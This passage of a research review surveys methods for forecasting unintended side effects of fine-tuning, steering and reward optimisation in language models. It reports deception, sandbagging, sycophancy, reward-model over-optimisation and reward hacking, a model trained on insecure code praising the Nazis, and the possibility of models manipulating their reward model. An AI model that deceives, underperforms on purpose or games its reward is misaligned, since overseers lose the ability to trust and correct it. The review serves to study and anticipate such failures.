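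Of the four grades of prediction, this study tests direction. The readers knew a side effect would occur and only had to say which one. They did not estimate its size or explain its cause.

### Forecasting whether a given failure will appear

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets a task in which "no change" is a possible outcome. The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will meaningfully increase a given failure mode, such as sycophancy, deception or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The benchmark has over 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

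Ten of the datasets contain replies with one kind of flaw in one subject, such as overconfident financial predictions. Six contain sound answers to factual questions. The other 16 come from two public collections of training data. In most of these 16, flawed replies make up 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples.

To measure each failure, Chen and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer each. They asked a model every question 20 times, before and after fine-tuning, and compared how often it chose the misaligned answer. The increase had to be statistically significant, and it also had to exceed a threshold

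τ = μ + Kσ

Here μ is the average change when the same model is fine-tuned on the six harmless datasets, σ is the standard deviation of those changes, and K is a multiplier chosen for each model to keep false positives at or below 5%. Suppose harmless training raises a model's rate of sycophantic answers by 0.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 2. The threshold is then 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.0 point, so a rise of 0.8 points doesn't count even if it is statistically significant. Ye and colleagues had no such control in their original collection but added a similar one to the later version.

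The researchers tested the forecasters on the five most capable models and on nine datasets, none of which they had used to develop their own forecasting system. This imitates the situation of a developer who has results from older models and wants to predict how a stronger one will respond to new data. Failures occurred in 95 of the 426 test questions, or 22%, so a forecaster that always answered "no" would be right 78% of the time.

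For that reason, Chen and colleagues used other measures. One is AUROC, the probability that the forecaster rated the failure as more likely on a randomly chosen question where it emerged than on one where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Another is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

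| Forecaster | Reads the data? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The model that will be fine-tuned | Yes | 0.45 |
| Leading language models | Yes | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned to forecast | Yes | 0.68 |
| How often the failure emerged in earlier runs | No | 0.71 |
| Leading models shown results from weaker models trained on the same data | Yes | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| The researchers' combined system | Yes | 0.80 |

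The forecaster in the fourth row uses only how often each failure has emerged in the past and never looks at the data. It ranks the cases better than any leading model that reads 100 examples and gives a probability. The combined system does better than both. Its Brier score is 0.134, compared with 0.153 for past frequency alone and 0.173 for forecasting 22% every time. On a version of the test where the failure emerged in half the cases, the system was right 69.7% of the time.

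### How the combined system works

An AI agent samples between 100 and 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. A second model uses the report to score how coherently the data pushes towards each failure. The system then combines four numbers, each expressed in standard deviations above or below its average in the training runs:

- α, how often this failure emerged in earlier runs
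- γ, how coherently the data pushes towards this failure
- B, the highest such score for any of the failures
- b, how often the model chose the misaligned answers before fine-tuning

The forecast probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where

z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

When all four numbers are average, the forecast is 12%. It rises to 48% if γ and B are both one standard deviation above average, and to 71% if α is too. γ and B almost always rise and fall together, and leaving γ out makes the forecasts no worse, so the minus sign before γ doesn't mean that coherently harmful data is safer.

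B matters so much because datasets that cause one failure usually cause several. In effect, the system estimates how harmful a dataset is overall, then adjusts for how common each failure is. Without the two scores based on the data, its AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.74. Reading the data helps more when predicting which dataset will cause a given failure. For that task, the failure's past frequency alone is no better than chance, because it gives every dataset the same forecast. Adding the model's starting rate brings the AUROC to 0.70, and reading the data brings it to 0.79.

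The system is much weaker at predicting how different models will respond to the same data. Only b depends on the model, and its contribution is small and statistically doubtful. Chen and colleagues see this as the clearest area for improvement.

The 426 questions are also not fully independent, because they come from only 27 combinations of model and dataset. When the researchers instead split the models and datasets at random 200 times, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82. The evidence that the system beats chance is therefore fairly strong, but how well it would do on a particular new dataset is uncertain.

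GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in both studies. It picked the intended behaviour from Ye and colleagues' list of eight 57% of the time, more than four times the rate of guessing, but on the balanced version of this benchmark it was right only 48.8% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Ye and colleagues' task requires only a ranking, and one of the eight behaviours is always right. In this benchmark, the model had to judge whether a change would pass a threshold without being given the threshold's value, and it had to reply with only a probability. When the researchers gave it the system's four numbers, it could rank the risks about as well as the system did, with its AUROC rising to 0.785, but the probabilities it gave were still poor, with a Brier score of 0.206.

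This benchmark also tests forecasts of direction. The forecasters predict whether a specified failure will increase by at least a threshold amount, but not how large the increase will be.

### Filtering the data by forecast

A forecast is more useful if it also shows which training examples to remove. Chen and colleagues used theirs to help another language model, acting as a classifier, find and delete the examples most likely to cause a failure. This also partly tests whether those examples cause the failure, because if they do, removing them should help more than removing the same number at random.

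They tried this on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public training dataset, and deleted 244 of them. The table shows how much fine-tuning then raised the rate of misaligned answers, averaged over 15 failure modes.

| Model | No filtering | Filtered by forecast | Same number deleted at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 points | 0.92 points | 4.08 points |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 points | 1.04 points | 1.71 points |
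| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 points | 1.17 points | 0.73 points |

Filtering by forecast worked better than random deletion on two models but worse on GPT-4.1. The researchers consider a change of about half a point on a single failure too small to matter in practice, and only Qwen3.5-4B's average improved by more than that compared with no filtering. UltraChat contains little harmful material, so they also tried a version in which 10% of the examples were sycophantic business advice. Filtering that version reduced the rise in misaligned answers by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and 59% on Nemotron.

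The benefit did not clearly carry over to conversation. An automated auditor held 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1, and a judge rated how concerning the model's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on the unfiltered data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The difference between the last two is too small to distinguish from chance.

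The classifier also missed most examples of sandbagging. A deliberately half-hearted answer to a coding question looks much like an honest, simple one. In a test mixture with known flaws, the classifier found only 2% of the sandbagging examples without the forecast and 21% with it.

Chen and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on 1,000 example replies, with one training recipe per model. Ye and colleagues used even smaller datasets. Commercial developers train on far more data, often with reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, a forecaster can inspect the tasks and the grader in advance, but not the replies that the grader will reward.

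## Forecasts made from a model's internal activations

Some side effects come from training data in which readers can find nothing unusual. *From Data to Behavior* describes lists of numbers written by a model that had been told it loved pandas. For example, when asked to extend 195, 323, 338, the model replied 343, 358, 373. A model fine-tuned on such lists names the panda as its favourite animal more often than before. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

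As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Developers can record a model's activations on the training data before training begins, and several groups have used them to forecast side effects.

### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and co-authors introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, build one as follows:

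1. Collect prompts that each have two replies, one showing the trait and one showing its opposite.
2. Run the model on both sets of replies and average its activations at each layer.
3. Subtract the second average from the first, which gives one candidate vector per layer.
4. Add each candidate to the activations while the model answers new questions, and keep the one that changes the trait most.

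Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (5, 2) for sycophantic replies and (2, −2) for candid ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length of 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A developer can then measure how far a training dataset's average activations lie along this direction, which is called the dataset's projection. A dataset with an average of (4, 3) has a projection of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, and one with an average of (1, 2) has a projection of 2.2. Training on the first dataset should make the model more sycophantic than training on the second.

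To turn the projection of 4.8 into a share of sycophantic replies, the developer would need results from earlier training runs. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a finding by Chen's group that a shift in activations towards a persona's direction can predict a change in behaviour.

### Similarity between values

Liu and colleagues tested whether persona vectors and similar measures can predict how training a model to follow one value affects its other values. They took 66 values, such as being honest and considerate towards third parties, from Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave.

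The researchers used four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each of 49 values, they trained every model twice, once on example replies and once with direct preference optimisation. This gave 392 trained models to compare with the forecasts. They left out models trained on the other 17 values because public preference data contained too few examples of them. They still measured how those 17 values changed in the 392 models.

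To measure a value, they gave the models scenarios in which it conflicted with another value and scored how well the model's choices supported it, from 0 to 1. There were 11,188 scenarios in total. If a is the score before training and a′ the score afterwards, the effect is

(a′ − a)/(1 − a) for a rise, and (a′ − a)/a for a fall

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the remaining gap, so the effect is 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

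To make the forecast, Liu and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the vectors of each pair of values, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. They then checked whether values with more similar vectors affected each other more favourably in training.

Forecasts from the best methods using activations had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects. Comparing the values' written descriptions gave only 0.05, so two values can have similar descriptions without changing together. Comparing the text of example replies worked better than comparing descriptions but not as well as using activations.

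A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranking. A similarity measure cannot account for all of the rest, because it gives the same forecast for the effect of A on B as for the effect of B on A. Liu and colleagues estimate that this limits the correlation to 0.89, based on a comparison of the measured effects with the average of the two directions for each pair. This estimate is inflated because each average includes the effect it is compared with. The same calculation would give about 0.7 even if the two directions were unrelated.

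The vectors come from general examples of each value, not from the training data. A developer can therefore make a forecast before choosing a dataset, but two datasets for the same value get the same forecast, even if only one of them is flawed. The forecasts also differ little between models. Liu and colleagues compared the pattern of similarities across models and training methods and found an average correlation of 0.84. A forecast for one model is therefore more likely to apply to another, but the vectors may reveal little about why two models respond differently to the same training.

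In a second test, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values. Before training, they calculated how similar the values in each set were on average. After training, they added a message to the conversation that violated the values, as though the model had written it, and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models trained on more similar values returned to them more often, with a correlation of 0.43. When similarity was measured from the values' written descriptions instead, the correlation was 0.12, which could easily be chance.

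### Injecting the data into an untrained model

*From Data to Behavior* proposes a forecast that does use the candidate training data. The researchers run the untrained model on the training examples and record the activations at the last token of each. They average these over the examples to get one vector h for every layer. Then they ask the untrained model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and change its activations a at each layer to

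a + αh

where α sets the strength of the injection. The share of answers that name the panda is the forecast for the model after training.

The researchers tried this on four datasets that favoured the panda, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom without mentioning them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each one.

| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
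| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts get the direction right for three of the four preferences but give very little indication of the size of the change. All four predict a rise of 7 to 13 points, while the actual changes range from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 89. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the method predicted that the model would name the panda 23.2% of the time, but the actual rate after training was 63.4%.

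A stronger injection doesn't solve this. With α at 2, the forecast for Reagan was about 20%. With α at 3, the model began to produce repetitive nonsense and the rate fell to 12% or less, so neither setting came close to 98.4%. The method also doesn't account for how much data the model will learn from, because an average over a hundred examples can be the same as an average over ten thousand. In the Reagan test, averaging 4 examples gave about the same forecast as averaging 256.

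The New York City forecast failed for a different reason. Training on a control dataset without the bias also reduced how often the model chose New York, to 0.8%. Fine-tuning itself seems to have removed the preference, and the biased data restored only a little of it. The injection method cannot account for this general effect of fine-tuning.

The researchers chose the α that brought out the preference most while the text stayed coherent, which also favours predicting a rise. They also counted small predicted shifts as no prediction, using thresholds that differed between models and tasks. A developer forecasting a new case would have to set α and the thresholds before seeing the outcome.

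The researchers also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers to prompts designed to provoke them. The rate before training was 40.8%.

| Training data | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, some about safety | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| Harmless instructions, none about safety | 52.1% | 44.9% |
| Secure code | 45.1% | 47.9% |
| Insecure code | 44.9% | 45.4% |

All four forecasts correctly predict a rise, though the first actual rise is only about one point. The method also correctly ranks the two instruction datasets against each other and the two code datasets against each other. But it predicts that both instruction datasets will do more harm than either code dataset, and the opposite happened. One possible reason is that the instruction datasets had 100 examples each and the code datasets had 6,000, a difference that averaging does not reflect.

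The main advantage is speed. On Qwen3-14B, the forecasts took 449 and 459 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with 2,519 and 1,708 seconds for fine-tuning. On Gemma-3-12B, they took about a tenth as long as fine-tuning. The method also picked up some biases that GPT-4o failed to find in the data, even when the researchers told it about subliminal learning and which bias to look for.

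### Side effects of steering

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it writes. Developers can use it to make a model more concise, for example, without training it. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measures what else steering changes in a model and tests whether those changes can be predicted.

The researchers listed 67 behaviours, including giving examples, showing empathy and detecting harmful intent, and made a steering vector for each. They tested the vectors on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, using five strengths and 96 prompts, which produced about 128,000 replies per model. A separate language model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed their target behaviour, and the researchers studied the side effects of those.

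Side effects were common. Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the pairs of behaviours tested showed a statistically significant effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while vectors in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation, in which steering tended to make replies either more elaborate, with more explanation and initiative, or more terse.

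The effects were often asymmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with a significant effect in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine similarity between two steering vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both effects in such a pair correctly. Even the best version of this measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

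Ong and colleagues therefore represent the behaviour they steer and the behaviour they measure with different vectors. Using 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary replies per model, they fit a probe r for each behaviour, which estimates its score from the activations at a later layer. They also fit a matrix W that estimates how activations at the steered layer carry through to that later layer. The forecast effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

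(W vᵢ) · rⱼ

where vᵢ is the steering vector for behaviour i.

Suppose that W leaves vectors unchanged, that A has steering vector (1, 0) and probe (1, −0.5), and that B has steering vector (0, 1) and probe (0.5, 1). The forecast change in B from steering A is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 0.5, while the forecast change in A from steering B is 0 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5. The cosine similarity of the two steering vectors is 0 in both cases.

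For the tenth of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less successful at ranking all the side effects. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was between 0.27 and 0.39, even though the researchers included only the 37 to 46 behaviours that their probes could recognise reliably. They describe side effects as "largely predictable", which fits the direction of the largest predicted effects much better than the ranking.

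The method doesn't predict how many points a behaviour will change by. The size of the change depends mostly on which behaviour it is, so a behaviour's average change in earlier steering experiments was a better guide than the method to which side effects would be largest. Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. When Ong and colleagues steered the model and gave the probes the true change in activations, the correlation was still only 0.27 to 0.45.

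The scores may also be unreliable. A second language model's scores closely matched the first's on the replies it rescored. But when one of the researchers rated replies without seeing the first model's scores, the researcher's ratings matched them well enough to meet the team's own standard for only four of 15 behaviours.

### How steering differs from training

These results are relevant to training because both steering and training can have unintended effects on behaviour. But steering adds the same vector at every token without changing the model's parameters, while training changes parameters, often in every layer, so its effects can depend much more on the prompt. For example, the model trained on poisoned fish recipes gave misaligned answers about a fishing trip but not about a road trip.

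Mukherjee and colleagues used unsafe medical advice to compare steering directly with training in Qwen2.5-14B. They fine-tuned only three neighbouring layers at a time, and the unsafe behaviour spread less to other subjects when those layers were later in the model. Steering produced the most unsafe answers at the middle layers, and how far the behaviour spread had no consistent relation to layer depth. The measurements of spread under steering were noisy at layers where steering had little effect, but they do not support using steering to predict how far a trained behaviour will spread.

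This matters for the injection method, which is also a form of steering. The method relies on the assumption that adding the average of the training data to a model's activations imitates training on that data. The results for Reagan and New York City suggest that the imitation is only rough.

### From one subject to another

Mukherjee and colleagues' own forecasts use a fitted line to predict a trained model's behaviour on one subject from its behaviour on another. They don't use activations, but they are a useful comparison for forecasts made before training.

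In each of 90 tests, the researchers fitted the line to four of the five models and used it to forecast the fifth model's results. They scored the forecasts with R², which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than always predicting the fifth model's average. R² was above 0.5 in 72 tests and above 0.9 in 32. It was below 0 in seven of the 50 tests of unsafe advice, but in none of the 40 tests of sycophancy.

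The forecasts remained about as good when the researchers left out both Qwen models together, with a median R² of 0.65 for unsafe advice and 0.92 for sycophancy. The method therefore doesn't require an earlier model closely related to the new one.

These forecasts are of an effect's size, which depends on how the replies are judged. Mukherjee and colleagues scored the same 547,156 replies with their own instructions and with the stricter ones from Betley and colleagues' work on insecure code. They classed 25.4% as unsafe with the first set and 4.3% with the second. Both sets of scores followed a line, but a forecast that 30% of replies will be unsafe means little unless it specifies the scoring instructions.

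Longer training mostly moves a model along the same line, so a developer might be able to use a short trial run to check whether a new model follows that line, and then estimate how far the behaviour would spread if the model learned it more thoroughly. This would still require some training, but less than a full run.

### Access, cost and naming the behaviour

| Method | Access needed | Work needed for a forecast | What it forecasts |
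|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between value vectors (Liu and colleagues) | Activations | Example replies for and against each value | Which values tend to rise or fall together |
| Injected data (*From Data to Behavior*) | Activations and training data | About 10% to 27% of the computing time of fine-tuning | Whether a behaviour will increase |
| Line between subjects (Mukherjee and colleagues) | The ability to fine-tune the model and read its replies | Several earlier models, plus fine-tuning the new one | How common a behaviour will be on another subject |
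| Steering forecast (Ong and colleagues) | Activations | 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary replies, scored for each behaviour | Which way steering will change a behaviour |

A company can read the activations of its own models, but outside researchers usually can't read those of a commercial model. They could still use Mukherjee and colleagues' method if the company lets customers fine-tune the model, because the method uses only the model's replies. Of the four methods, it is the only one that has predicted the size of side effects with much success, and the only one that requires training the model first.

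The table does not include the work of checking that a method can be trusted. Liu and colleagues needed hundreds of trained models to measure how predictive their similarities are, and Ong and colleagues needed 128,000 steered replies per model. A developer who applies these results to a very different model or kind of training is assuming that they still hold.

All four methods require someone to name the behaviour in advance. The injection method needs test questions about it, the value vectors and probes need examples or scores, and the line between subjects needs a judge who knows what to look for. Once the vectors or probes exist, checking dozens of behaviours takes little more work than checking one, so a developer can check a long list. But none of these methods would have revealed that outdated bird names make a model answer as if it were the nineteenth century unless that behaviour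 had already been on the list.

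## Arguments for and against full predictability

Side effects would be fully predictable if a developer could say before training which behaviours would change and by how much. None of the six trade-offs meets that standard.

| Training objective | Side effect | Direction known beforehand? | Size known beforehand? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones | More guessing | Yes, from the scoring rule | No | A mathematical argument, then experiments that changed the reward |
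| Warm replies | More errors, especially when users state false beliefs | Yes, as a hypothesis | No | A controlled experiment |
| Safe replies to harmful requests | Lower scores on tests of ability | Yes, since at least 2022 | No | Routine tests before and after training |
| Business skills and resistance to adversarial agents (Claude Opus 4.7) | Dishonesty | Partly, from experiments on small models | No | Anthropic's own investigation, with no published method |
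| Insecure code | Harmful answers on unrelated subjects | No | No | By accident |
| Admitting to false answers | More false answers | Yes | No | Tests on new questions |

No one published an estimate of the effect's size before measuring it in any of the six cases. Researchers foresaw the direction most easily when they could see the cause in the reward or the example replies. For instance, half of the answers in the honesty training were false, so Li and colleagues expected the model to give more false answers. The model trained on insecure code praised the Nazis, although nothing in the code pointed to this, and the experts Betley's group surveyed had not expected it.

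The six cases in the table can't show how often side effects are predictable in general, because they include only side effects that someone found. Researchers who expect a side effect are more likely to test for it, which makes side effects look more predictable than they are. Surprising results attract more attention, which has the opposite effect.

### What incentives reveal

One argument for predictability is that the developer chooses the reward and can work out what it favours. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the economics of incentives to AI agents. It compares this approach to an auctioneer's, who can raise revenue without understanding how the human brain makes choices. Similarly, a developer can see, without knowing how the model works internally, that right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing.

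However, Bergemann and colleagues also stress that the preferences a model acquires in training are opaque. We can tell from the reward which behaviour would score best, but not whether training will produce it. Granite, for example, learned to abstain on every medical question even though answering some of them would have scored better. The argument is also less useful when a model is trained to imitate example replies, as with the warm replies and the insecure code. The objective then favours copying the examples, and the side effect depends on what else the model learns from them.

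### A law for over-optimising a reward model

To predict the size of an effect, a developer needs something like a regular curve that can be extended from early measurements. The best-known example involves reward models, which are imperfect stand-ins for human judgement. Because they are imperfect, a developer who optimises too hard against one gets replies that score well but that people like less.

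Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of replies. They then optimised a version of GPT-3 against these smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, in which GPT-3 writes n replies to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

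To measure how far each method had moved the model from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is zero if the two versions give every reply the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. For best-of-n it is close to log n − 1, using the natural logarithm. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true reward R follows these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

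Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is zero for the starting model. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate at which true reward rises, and β determines how soon the reward model's errors outweigh the gains. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to replies unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping.

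With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n formula gives these values:

| d | Gain (αd) | Loss (βd²) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

True reward peaks at d = α/2β = 5 and returns to zero at d = α/β = 10, beyond which the model is worse than it was at the start. These round numbers only illustrate the shape of the curve, because reaching d = 5 with best-of-n would take about 200 billion replies to each prompt. If β were 0.2, the peak would be half as high and would come at d = 2.5, which would take about 1,400 replies to each prompt.

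Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, where d is about 2.4. The formula still fitted well when they tested it on up to 60,000 replies, where d is about 3.2. This was a real forecast, though only modestly beyond the original range. The formula's constants also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the researchers could use them to predict the peak true reward for different sizes, but the constants changed less regularly with the amount of training data.

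A developer has to fit the law's constants before using it to make a forecast, and a small error in an early measurement can change that forecast a lot. Suppose the true reward is 0.9 at d = 1 and 1.6 at d = 2. Dividing each reward by d gives α − β = 0.9 and α − 2β = 0.8, so α = 1, β = 0.1 and the forecast peak is at d = 5. If noise made the second measurement 1.5 instead, β would be 0.15 and the forecast peak would be at d = 3.5.

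The constants also don't carry over between the methods. In the reinforcement learning formula, α = 1 and β = 0.1 would put the peak at a d of about 8,100. But for a given score from the reward model, the true reward was similar under both methods. Best-of-n requires no further training, so a developer could use it as a rough preview of reinforcement learning.

Even a well-fitted curve forecasts only overall quality, not whether the model will start to flatter users, pad its answers or do something else that the reward model wrongly rewards.

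### How the law has held up

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the law to methods such as direct preference optimisation, which don't use a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula had half the typical error of a quadratic curve when GPT-4's judgements served as the true reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offer an explanation for the initial rise and add a ceiling. In their mathematical model, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

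√min(log M, K)

where K is the divergence, equal to d², and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. The gain at first grows in proportion to d. Once K reaches about log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more benefit, and only more comparisons can raise the ceiling. They raise it slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log M by only about 40%.

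Aouad and colleagues tested the ceiling over that range, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. Their formula accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak reward. A plain logarithm of M fitted almost as well, and slightly better in two of the ten set-ups. The results are therefore stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

The law doesn't apply to every reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. For example, if a reward model scores every reply one point too high, it still ranks them correctly, and selecting by its score does no harm. How true reward changes depends on whether the reward model's errors favour the replies that optimisation selects.

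Gao and colleagues also derived the expected effect of splitting training into k equal rounds and retraining the reward model on fresh ratings between them. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the true reward rises by βd log k. With β = 0.5 and d = 4, two rounds add about 1.4 and four add about 2.8, so each extra round adds less than the one before. This roughly matches later work described in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), where retraining slowed over-optimisation but the gains shrank with each round.

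The main gap in the evidence is that Gao's group, the 2024 extension and Aouad's group all used a model's judgement as the true reward. People may make different mistakes from a model, and they sometimes prefer replies that are bad for them. Gao and colleagues also warn that the law may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

### Behaviours that move together

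Forecasting would be much easier if behaviours changed together, because a developer could predict a few underlying changes and work out the rest from them. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) describes a method that represents many abilities of different model families with a few shared numbers, which it uses to predict performance on new tasks. Side effects show a similar pattern. In Ong and colleagues' steering experiments, a single contrast between elaborate and terse replies accounted for most of the variation, and in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, datasets that caused one failure usually caused several.

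The shared pattern is most useful for predicting averages. The 2024 paper cites two findings that average benchmark scores are predictable while scores on individual tasks are noisy. A developer worried about one rare but serious behaviour can't rely on an average, because the shared pattern may not account for how that behaviour varies.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on another regularity. Models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, even if their size or design differs, but only if the pretraining data stays the same. Side effects often come from a change in the data, which limits the use of this regularity for forecasting them.

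### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that smooth overall progress can hide sudden changes in particular abilities, such as arithmetic in GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion version 8% of the time, and the 175-billion version 80% of the time. The paper compares this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for a season.

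Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. One of their examples was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. DeepMind's smaller Gopher models did no better than chance on it, but the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20% above chance.

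Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed the jumps to how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a correct answer |
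|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Steady improvement on each token would then look like a sudden new ability. Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation. On six tasks, they found that the loss improved in small models even while accuracy stayed near chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose an answer.

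Later evidence supports parts of both positions. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous measures remove some but not all of the jumps. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes findings that abilities follow pretraining loss more closely than model size, and that an ability often appears once the loss falls below a threshold.

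Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that chance also affects whether a model gains a capability. They trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds to set the starting parameters and the order of the data. When they tested the models on longer numbers than those in training, many runs either clearly succeeded or clearly failed. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with model size, but someone who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump in performance.

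Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language model. They reset part of Qwen2.5-0.5B in 80 different ways and trained each version on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some models scored near 0% because they had not learned to answer in the right format, while the others scored at least 25%, which is chance level. The two groups remained distinct when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the choice of metric alone did not create the split. Versions of the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B all scored around chance or better.

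For an ability that appears in only some training runs, the best forecast is a probability. If 30% of runs would score 80% and the rest 0%, the average is 24%, but no model would score close to that. Some side effects may behave the same way. When Ye and colleagues repeated their training runs, some datasets did not reproduce the intended behaviour.

### Too many possibilities to check

One objection to full predictability is that nobody can list everything a model might do. Ye and colleagues consider the space of possible side effects too large to check. Ganguli and colleagues add that a behaviour can stay unknown until someone happens to enter an input that produces it. They cite AI Dungeon, a game that used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy role-play, where players found ways to make the model discuss any subject.

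A developer can therefore never be sure that nothing else has changed. Developers can still try to forecast behaviours that someone has named, and they mostly worry about a limited number of serious ones. A change that nobody listed may also affect something on the list. For instance, a test of general knowledge might have revealed a change in the model trained on outdated bird names, because it said that the United States has 38 states.

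A related objection is that the parts of a training recipe can interact. A recipe with 20 components, such as datasets and reward signals, has 190 pairs of components and 2²⁰ (about 1.05 million) subsets. At one training run a day, testing every pair would take about six months and testing every subset nearly 2,900 years. The order and amount of each component may matter too. Interactions also occur in practice. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o each looked beneficial when tested separately, and adding ordinary bird names strengthened the effect of the outdated ones.

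The number of combinations matters less if most components act independently. If the side effect of a recipe is the sum of one effect for each component and one extra effect for each pair, a developer with 20 components has to estimate only 20 + 190 = 210 numbers. Fewer runs may be enough if most pairs have no extra effect. This approach fails if an effect appears only when three or more components are present. Developers have not published enough results to show how common such interactions are in commercial training.

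### Replies that don't exist yet

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so nobody can read it in advance. Each update also changes what the model will generate next. A rare habit that gets a slightly higher score can become more common, which gives training more chances to strengthen it.

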